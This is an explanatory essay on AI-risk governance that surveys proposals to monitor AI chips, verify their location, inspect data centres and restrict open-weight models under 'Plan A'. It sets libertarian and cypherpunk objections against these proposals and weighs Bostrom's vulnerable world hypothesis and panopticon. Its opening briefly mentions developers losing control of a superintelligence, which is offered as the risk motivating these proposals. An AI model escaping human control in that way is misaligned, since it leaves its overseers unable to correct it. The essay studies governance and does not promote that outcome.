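# Surveillance in AI-risk governance proposals and the libertarian objections to it

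## What AI-risk proposals would monitor, and why this troubles libertarians who fear AI

Several proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe would have governments track the specialised chips that run AI systems. Modest versions would register who buys the chips. Others would send inspectors into data centres, or check what kind of computation the machines are doing. The people behind these proposals fear that someone will use AI to make a weapon or cripple hospitals and power plants. Many also fear that companies will build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every mental task, and lose control of it.

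Some people who take these dangers seriously are libertarians, or close to it. They want the state to do little beyond protecting people from force and fraud, and they expect officials to misuse or bungle new powers. The proposals pose an awkward choice for them, because the measure that might prevent the catastrophe would also strengthen institutions they distrust. The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for a monitored slowdown of AI development by the United States and China. Critics responded with phrases such as "global panopticon".

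### Why the proposals start with chips

Compute is the processing power that AI systems use. Companies use it for training, which builds a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the system performs well, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users or do work. Both happen mostly on AI chips, which are data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of Plan A's text, puts the price of an H100 at $40,000 in his July 2026 essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

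Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act sets extra duties above 10^25. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training, and a real run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and the chips alone would cost more than a billion dollars.

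*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through chips. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold them, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and knows how fast each one runs. And very few firms design or make them. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, July 2026) names Nvidia and Huawei among the handful of designers, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the few manufacturers. A 2023 article in Asterisk adds the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that TSMC uses. The finished chips are concentrated too. In their summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that governments could require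 owners to declare.

Computing power is still only a proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would not cover a harmful model trained with as little compute. Heim and colleagues concede this, and also that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. They also warn that compute governance could expose private data, prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that "some things are better ungoverned".

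### A scale of intrusiveness

"Monitoring" can mean anything from recording serial numbers in a register to putting a microphone in every home. This section covers the possibilities from least to most intrusive.

1. Registering chip sales. AI chips already carry unique numbers that are hard to remove. In the scheme that Asterisk describes, a registry would match each number to an owner, update the entry whenever the chip changed hands, and record damaged and retired chips. A know-your-customer rule (KYC), which obliges a seller to identify its buyers, would feed such a registry.

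2. Verifying chip location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds, there and back, cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The check can show that a chip is not in a forbidden country without revealing what it is doing.

3. Inspecting data centres. Under Plan A, American and Chinese auditors would visit each other's licensed sites to confirm that the declared chips are there and that the monitoring equipment works.

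4. Verifying workloads. A developer registers a training run in advance, and the chips occasionally store a "snapshot" of their computations. A regulator then compares the snapshots with the declared plan. Yonadav Shavit, a researcher then at Harvard, proposed this method, with processing meant to keep the developer's most sensitive information out of the regulator's hands.

5. Reading users' exchanges with AI. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen of its staff debated whether to alert the authorities. The company decided against it. Months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Canada.

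6. Monitoring researchers. A ban on certain kinds of AI research, such as the one in the draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), needs some way of learning what researchers are working on. Officials might keep a list of people with the relevant skills and interview them from time to time.

7. Monitoring everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device that continuously films and records its wearer.

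Registration, location checks and inspections tell an authority about objects and the companies that own them, whereas the exchanges at step 5 include the medical worries, business plans and political opinions that people bring to chatbots. Much of the dispute is about whether equipment that an authority installs for step 4 would also work for step 5. Heim and colleagues are fairly hopeful, because a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster usually draws on data stored on site. An inspector can therefore learn something about a workload without looking at its contents. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn is more critical of Plan A's design, arguing in the July 2026 essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that its optical taps would let governments access inference traffic as plain text, which would make surveillance of nearly anything that runs through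 an AI "technically trivial".

A society won't necessarily take these steps in this order. In the OpenAI case, a private company was already reading some of its users' conversations, for its own reasons and under its own rules, without needing a chip registry or inspectors.

### The liberties at stake

The most obvious objection is the loss of privacy. Eric Hughes, a programmer, defined privacy in 1993 as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". By that definition, a person loses some privacy as soon as someone else decides what to reveal about them, even if no official ever acts on the information.

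A second commitment is the freedom to compute and to publish. Libertarians tend to regard running a program on one's own machine as much like thinking, and releasing one as much like speech. Plan A would restrict this freedom by banning, from about 2030, the training of new open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A third commitment is to limits on government searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and its drafters had in mind the general warrants that let British officers search without naming a suspect or a place. A scheme that inspects every large computing site, without suspicion against any of them, looks to critics like a return to that practice. The technologist Ramez Naam wrote that Plan A's restrictions violate "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", the First of which protects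 speech.

The last is a fear of concentrated power, which gives libertarians reasons both to oppose monitoring and to support it. An authority that could monitor and halt the world's AI chips would hold a power no government has had. But a company or government that reached superintelligence first, with nobody monitoring it, might hold even more. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained in July 2026 that many of Plan A's critics overlook this second danger.

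### The cypherpunk inheritance

These commitments have a history among people who think about AI. In the late 1980s, a circle formed in California around the magazine *Extropy*. The Extropians hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life and intelligence, and they mostly trusted markets over states to bring that about. Their membership overlapped with that of the cypherpunks, a group Hughes founded in 1992 with John Gilmore and Tim May. A biographical note at Elon University describes the cypherpunks as a mix of cryptographers, privacy advocates and digital anarchists. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Hughes called privacy necessary for an open society and freedom of speech even more fundamental. The cypherpunks wrote encryption software and gave it away so that privacy would not depend on a government's goodwill. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did much to make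 AI risk a subject of study, both posted to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, so the present argument is partly between people from the same community.

Five weeks after Hughes dated his manifesto, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authorisation could combine the halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the investigators' access and keep the encryption. The chip found few buyers, and by 1996 the administration had abandoned it. Meanwhile, US export law treated strong encryption as a munition. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years because PGP, his program for encrypting email, had spread abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish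 encryption code, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that his source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in early 2000, before the court could do so.

People who remember the Clipper chip will be wary of a chip with a government mechanism inside it, and Plan A would eventually give both the United States and China a way to halt AI chips remotely. The comparison is limited, though, because Clipper was designed to give the government access to ordinary people's private calls, while a register of H100s records industrial equipment that hardly anyone owns. Clipper is closer to step 5 on the scale.

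### Unease among the worried

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has left the fullest record of the conflict. In 2011 he described himself in the libertarian journal Cato Unbound as a "government-distrusting minarchist" (someone who wants a minimal state). He said his libertarianism rested mainly on the factual belief that bright ideas for government action go wrong about nine times in ten, and that he would give up libertarianism in a world where such ideas usually worked. By April 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he was asking for a treaty that would gather the chips used for large AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. As a "childhood reader of Heinlein and Orwell", he wrote, he would not stoop to pretending this was anything but "an invocation of force".

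He defends the change in two steps. First, he argues that the response should depend on who gets hurt. If a product endangers only willing customers, he would leave the matter to them and the seller. If it harms bystanders, a city or country may legislate, and if it kills people on the other side of the planet, a treaty is needed. He thinks superintelligence belongs in the last group. Second, he argues that lawful force at its best is predictable and avoidable, because people can learn the rules and keep them.

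That defends the penalties better than it defends the monitoring. A company that obeys the treaty avoids punishment but still faces inspection, because inspectors have to watch compliant companies to find the others. His old test also remains awkward for him, because a worldwide chip treaty is a very large bright idea. He does report finding politicians "a lot more sensible, in some real-life cases" than libertarian writing had led him to expect. His example is a proposed moratorium on data centres, whose backers added export limits after he pointed out that a national ban would not stop AI built abroad. This is one example, and it concerns how a proposal was drafted rather than how it would be administered.

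Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, would like to roll back much existing regulation. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (July 2026), he declined to endorse the plan and saw "obvious dangers from centralization and expansion of government power" in it. He nonetheless thinks that by default everyone will probably die, and that gentle remedies do not help much. He concluded that "any solution will involve the sacrifice of sacred values", and he counted human survival among those values.

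Alexander is troubled much more by holding back technology than by the charge of surveillance, which he thinks is false. In *Introducing Plan A* he wrote that holding back technology has historically been among the worst bets, that this cannot mean never worrying about any technology, and that such considerations had been "haunting" him. He does grant that the ban on new open-weight models is "a genuine cost to freedom". Buterin, whose remarks Mowshowitz reprints at length, is undecided. He would side with the plan's detractors if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would stand closer to its supporters if he were confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

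### Four positions

People who feel this conflict have resolved it in different ways. Some accept the monitoring because they think the danger justifies whatever prevention requires. Yudkowsky accepts monitoring of chips, and Bostrom's argument, if its premises hold, would justify monitoring the whole population.

Others would narrow the monitoring. Alexander defends checks on chip factories, large buyers and data centres as ordinary industrial regulation. Dean Ball is a classical liberal who doubts that AI will kill everyone. He opposes almost all AI regulation, but in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) he makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and banks. He argues that no company could pay for the damage, so none has enough reason to prevent it. He also expects the national-security agencies to intervene once they grasp what AI can do, and he wants sceptics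 of the state to set limits on its role before that happens.

A third group would limit monitoring by using hardware and cryptography that let an inspector confirm that a developer is following a rule but learn little else. Heim and colleagues recommend such privacy-preserving techniques. Buterin makes the related point that some kinds of "pause button" concentrate power far more than others, and he thinks designers could still improve on the ones proposed so far.

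The rest reject the monitoring system. Naam called Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism", though he also regards the threat it addresses as made up, and Mowshowitz observes that most people who equate compute controls with dictatorship doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. 1a3orn's objection does not depend on that doubt. If the whole economy comes to run on AI, as Plan A expects, access to all AI activity is access to nearly everything people do, and such access looks worse the more powerful one expects AI to become.

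## Bostrom's argument for preventive surveillance in a vulnerable world

The chip proposals rely on the most powerful computing equipment being scarce, expensive and hard to hide. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), Nick Bostrom asked what governments could do about a dangerous technology that anybody could make at home. He concluded that a general defence against such inventions would require states to watch everyone, everywhere, in real time. He did not conclude that states should build such a system, though many readers thought he had.

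The worry that a scientific society might destroy itself is at least as old as the atomic bomb. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes Bertrand Russell, who asked the House of Lords in 1945 whether such a society could continue to exist or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction". Russell proposed abolishing war, but Bostrom's argument also covers destruction by private individuals, which peace between states would not prevent.

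### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm along with the good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

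Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough to make one.

Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government believed him and banned nuclear physics, it would have to close university departments, and some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason. Bostrom points out that when many people can each act alone, at least one of them is almost certain to do so. If 300 people know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that somebody publishes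 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent.

The government could then try to control the ingredients. It might seize batteries and ban glass, but broken glass would lie around for years. Meanwhile some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the authorities respond with paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

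### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom states the hypothesis as a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
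- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. In a population of 8 billion, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that this is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of population. World GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

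Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below extinction, but he wanted the harm to be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He presumes that even people who are "highly suspicious of government surveillance" would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. A libertarian can agree with this and still doubt that the surveillance is truly necessary.

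The hypothesis also includes no date by which the dangerous technology must appear. It would be true even if that technology were invented in the year 3000, but an invention that distant would be a poor reason to install surveillance cameras now.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, and surveillance of individuals is much more useful against some than others.

| Bostrom's example | How the devastation happens | Would watching individuals prevent it? |
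|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type-1) | A weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people suffice | Yes, if police can intercept nearly everyone who tries |
| "Safe first strike" (Type-2a) | States or other powerful actors have strong incentives to use a devastating capability | Doubtful, and stronger state control might make conflict worse |
| "Worse global warming" (Type-2b) | A great many people each do slight damage because it benefits them | Usually unnecessary, because officials can penalise polluters afterwards |
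| "Surprising strangelets" (Type-0) | Well-meaning people misjudge a hidden risk, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet | Hardly, because nobody intends any harm |

The case for watching everyone therefore comes almost entirely from "easy nukes". Bostrom's own AI example belongs with "safe first strike". In a footnote he describes a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose to a rival willing to take greater risks. His remedy for such incentives is global governance, including inspections as intrusive as the case requires. This looks more like a treaty on chips than a requirement that everyone wear a camera. AI would also belong with "easy nukes" if it let ordinary people cause mass destruction, which depends partly on how much dangerous models cost to train.

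### Why he finds the other remedies too weak

The hypothesis depends on technology continuing to develop while the three features of the default condition persist. Civilisation could in principle escape by changing any of these four things. Bostrom first considers stopping technological development and changing people's motives, but finds both inadequate.

A complete halt to technological development would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere, and Bostrom thinks that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours selective restraint, for example on research into enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. He also recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can delay the danger, but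 it does not solve the problem if defence remains much harder than attack even once both technologies are mature.

Changing people's motives would reduce the risk only modestly. Nobody knows how many malicious people a given black ball would require, so Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over orders of magnitude. If the number required could be anywhere from one to 10,000, the range spans four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of malicious people covers only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3, so the chance that enough of them remain falls by 0.3/4, or about 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove 5 or 10 per cent of the risk.

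Deterrence fails against people who do not mind dying or going to prison. Censorship fails because someone else will rediscover the idea. Controls on materials work well for nuclear weapons, but they would be useless if a weapon's ingredients were as common as glass and batteries. This leaves preventive policing to stop individuals, and global governance to restrain states. Some dangers would require both, because a state might refuse to police its own people. Bostrom writes that a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would resemble a "failed state" that harbours pirates and terrorists.

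None of these rejected remedies would work against every possible black ball, but a government with a more modest aim could combine several of them. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers, and close monitoring of a few firms that make DNA to order so that customers need not own the machines. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not last. But someone who thinks the most likely dangers are foreseeable and have bottlenecks of this kind can accept his reasoning and stop well short of mass surveillance.

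### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a society in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. Software interprets the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and nearby objects. If it detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, including most indoor spaces and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of how a government might use the system.

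Bostrom also gives the surveillance system privacy protections. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI systems and people monitor the officers for abuse. These measures would offer real protection against a voyeuristic or corrupt employee, but much less against a government that wanted to investigate its opponents, because that government would decide what counted as an investigation.

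The panopticon would also bypass encryption, the defence on which the cypherpunks relied. Bostrom observes that authorities would not need to break it, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

Bostrom argues that monitoring everyone may soon be affordable. If the cost of monitoring one person fell to about $140 a year, he writes, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This was slightly too optimistic in 2019, when the population was about 7.7 billion and world GDP, at market exchange rates, was a little under $90 trillion, making the share about 1.2 per cent. The claim now holds, because monitoring 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion a year and world GDP has passed $112 trillion.

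Bostrom assumes the $140 figure and gives no breakdown of it. It comes to 38 cents a day, which would have to pay for the tag, the data storage, the analysis and the officers. In a country where GDP per person is under $1,000, the system would take more than 14 per cent of GDP, so richer countries would presumably have to pay for it. Bostrom considers it plausible that the system, if it worked as advertised, would save money overall by nearly eliminating many forms of crime.

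### False alarms and missed plotters

Whether preventive surveillance could work depends partly on how rare the dangerous people are. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, a world of 8 billion contains 8,000 such people. A detector that identified all of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 8 million innocent people, and only about one flagged person in 1,000 would be dangerous.

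Bostrom mentions two policies that can be compared with this result. One is to imprison people in advance whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. The other is to imprison a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, which he expects the public would strongly support after a few great cities had been destroyed. The detector flags about ten times too many innocent people for either policy. To reach a hundred innocents per plotter, it could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000, and governments would still be imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

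In the panopticon, though, an officer checks the feed after an alarm, before anyone is imprisoned. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, it would raise 8 million false alarms daily. At ten minutes each, about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts could review them all, which is not many for a system that costs more than a trillion dollars a year. If the officers correctly dismissed 999 in every 1,000 false alarms, about 8,000 innocent people a day would face further investigation.

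So the low base rate does not make the system unworkable, but it does mean that a stranger would watch each innocent person's private life about once every 1,000 days. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that a random panel of 100 citizens could review each suspicious feed and vote on it. With 8 million alarms a day, this would require 800 million daily viewings, or one for every ten people on Earth.

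Missed plotters are a harder problem. A detector that overlooked 1 per cent of the 8,000 plotters would leave 80 free. In "easy nukes" the result might be 80 ruined cities, which civilisation could perhaps survive. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single missed plotter would be enough to cause those deaths. The system would therefore have to be nearly perfect in the cases that most justify building it, and its designers would have almost no real plots to learn from. Making it more sensitive would normally produce more false alarms.

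### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not. He also grants that surveillance on this scale could help despots suppress rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. People who believed they were always "on the record" might become timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently, because no rival society would be left to show a better way.

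Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, but he does not judge the overall balance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. This seems to overstate the case for surveillance, because the hypothesis would also be true if the only black ball were an unstable arms race between states. The relevant probability is that an "easy nukes" technology will arrive fairly soon and that narrower controls will not contain it, which may be much lower.

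Bostrom comes closest to a recommendation when he discusses timing. He argues against waiting for a particular danger to appear, because a reliable surveillance system would take many years to set up, whereas a blogger might explain how to misuse a new biological discovery within days of its publication. He suggests that governments could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes Julian Sanchez, a libertarian writer on surveillance, who warned that such an architecture would be "difficult to dismantle". The economist Bryan Caplan goes further and treats lasting totalitarianism as a global catastrophic risk. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic, and that even some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

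Many readers have overlooked Bostrom's qualifications. When he presented the idea at a TED conference, Futurism reported him as arguing that mass surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity. According to a transcript on Amara, he had introduced the hypothesis more tentatively, as an attempt to think about "a structural feature of the current human condition". Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, similarly describe him as advocating urgent and exceptional measures. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that they have misunderstood him, because the measures Bostrom discusses grow with the size of the threat.

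In his summary for policymakers, Bostrom says that a *general* capacity to deal with inventions that democratise mass destruction would require worldwide real-time surveillance, and that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. Some of his defenders understate this claim. A commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's 2022 essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* wrote that Bostrom is "frequently misread", and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. Bostrom's claim is conditional, but he meant it to influence policy.

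### Is the world vulnerable?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen named the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. This is the hypothesis that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance remain as weak as they are now. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. Their thresholds also differ, because Nielsen's is civilisation being "extinguished" and Bostrom's is 15 per cent of people dying. A technology that reliably killed a fifth of humanity would therefore make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense while leaving it friendly in Nielsen's.

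Nielsen writes that for most of his life he implicitly believed in a friendly world, and he thinks many technology enthusiasts still assume one without arguing for it. He doubts it because understanding uncovers dangers that nobody had suspected. For example, Admiral William Leahy, a weapons expert, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin protective layer. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they knew enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, one of them might set the whole surface alight. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example just needs to be conceivable.

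Nielsen argues that an easy route to destruction could exist even if nature and chance have not found it, because chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a scientist who understands a problem can search directly for the dangerous ones. This is a good reason not to be sure that the world is friendly, but it does not show how likely a black ball is. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since no number of harmless inventions could show that the next will be harmless.

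Nielsen adds that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less destructive in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. If so, better defences might turn a black ball grey even after someone has drawn it. Nielsen sees a large overlap between this idea and Vitalik Buterin's programme of speeding up defensive technologies, though he notes that markets supply too little safety when its benefits go to everyone. He is very reluctant to accept the panopticon and suspects there are alternatives, but he also asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could both protect liberty and prevent catastrophe.

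The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he responded to a draft of Bostrom's paper. Many people in technology were saying that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He later added a remark by Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar an AK-47 was about as lethal as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

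This is evidence against the idea that the world is visibly sliding towards "easy nukes", but weaker evidence against the vulnerable world hypothesis, which allows for a sudden break. A graph of explosive power drawn in 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. If black balls arrive without a trend, however, governments cannot use one to predict when surveillance will become necessary, and would have to justify it by the mere possibility of a black ball.

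Hanson's second objection is about method. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he fears that policy built around unlikely extremes will also go badly, because people cannot easily weigh an extreme scenario that favours more government against one that favours less. Bostrom said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because, he argued, they were already well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new and unappreciated benefits of governance should look equally hard for such harms. The objection is fair, since Bostrom's paper gives a detailed typology of technological disasters but only one paragraph on the disasters that a world government might cause.

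### Would surveillance make the world safer?

Critics within the effective altruism movement have accepted the danger Bostrom describes but questioned surveillance as the remedy. They argue that even if well-meaning people ran a system that worked, had voters' approval and covered every country, its subjects would have less room to try out unpopular ideas, because people who know they are being watched tend to keep to the mainstream. They also doubt each of these assumptions. If the system missed plots, it would create a false sense of security, and governments might neglect vaccines or emergency plans. If one country stayed out, plotters could move there. People who wanted to do great harm could also seek jobs inside the surveillance agency, which would give them more power than most weapons.

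Other effective altruists have answered that these losses are small compared with human extinction. People got used to street cameras and might get used to tags. This reply holds only if the system would prevent extinction without creating a permanent tyranny, and both points are in dispute.

Ćirković thinks surveillance might increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who want to destroy civilisation (the "apocalyptic residual"). Heavier surveillance could then create more of them, which would justify still heavier surveillance.

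A novel is weak evidence for this, and Bostrom's arithmetic limits how much it would matter. If halving the residual reduces the risk by about 7.5 percentage points, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much. Repression would have to multiply the number of such people many times over to cancel the benefit of a system that stopped nearly all of them, but would only have to double it to cancel the benefit of a system that stopped half.

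Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies before anyone develops them. Because technologies build on one another, he thinks researchers could identify the dangerous branches in advance and avoid them. Bostrom's account of invention does leave too little room for such foresight. But the map would also help anyone looking for a dangerous technology, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information. Someone would have to guard the map, and perhaps monitor the researchers who could recreate it.

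Hobson and Corry overstate what Bostrom recommends, but they identify a difficulty that does not depend on their reading of him. Governments have traditionally claimed emergency powers against a threat, such as an approaching army. A risk is only a condition that makes some future harm possible, and it may never go away. They fear that treating risks as threats would spread emergency measures through ordinary life, under the control of a global security elite. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close, for instance when someone invents a defence. That would give officials a reason to switch off a system built against one known weapon, but not a system built against weapons nobody has yet imagined, because no discovery could rule those out.

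## The view that monitoring chips is ordinary industrial regulation

Bostrom's panopticon would have to cover everyone because anyone might build an "easy nuke" in a kitchen. Building a frontier AI, by contrast, takes a warehouse of scarce and expensive machines. People who expect this to stay true think governments could inspect a few chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them, and leave everybody else alone.

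Scott Alexander argues in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that monitoring chips is ordinary industrial regulation. He recalls a story, whose source he admits he cannot find, about a Washington insider who found technology people infuriating. Whenever the insider proposed an obvious rule, they warned that only a world dictatorship could enforce it, and he had to tell them that officials had regulated eggs or milk that way for fifty years. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what Plan A would build.

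### What Plan A would build

*AI 2040*, a plan by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. Neither government trusts the other, so each needs a way to see whether the other is cheating.

Monitoring would start with new chips. Few companies design or make them, so the two governments can order those companies to sell only to licensed customers, and can send inspectors to check. A buyer such as Google would register, accept inspections and ask permission before reselling a chip.

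Next, the governments would trace existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that investigators could find the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The authors estimate that investigators could find 98.5 per cent. Owners would then move their chips to the licensed sites, or "whitesites", that the other country's auditors inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for these sites to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results, so the plan needs no global regulator.

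The chips that investigators miss are a bigger problem than the percentage suggests. Alexander assumes that China would hide as many as it could and use them to train a dangerous military AI. The plan estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. But one reader pointed out that the plan's median estimate for a hidden Chinese project is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before any allowance for detection. That is small compared with the public projects, but that many chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days.

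Past enforcement also gives some reason to doubt the 98.5 per cent figure. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still arrive. Universities acquire some, traders ship others through South-East Asia, and others come through a $4.6 billion importer that was already under American scrutiny. Kondi found these routes in Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data, so smuggling does leave evidence. Under Plan A, Chinese officials would have agreed to help investigate such evidence, although the plan also assumes that those officials may be hiding chips themselves.

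Developers would have to publish their research. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes this as the main way the two countries would decide what to regulate. Each would look at the other's work and propose bans on whatever alarmed it. She writes that, to a first approximation, everyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Data centres that serve customers would stay private.

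Publication would also help a hidden project. The plan's designers answer that it could copy algorithms but not chips. They would therefore hold back improvements in algorithms and let AI advance mainly through additional chips.

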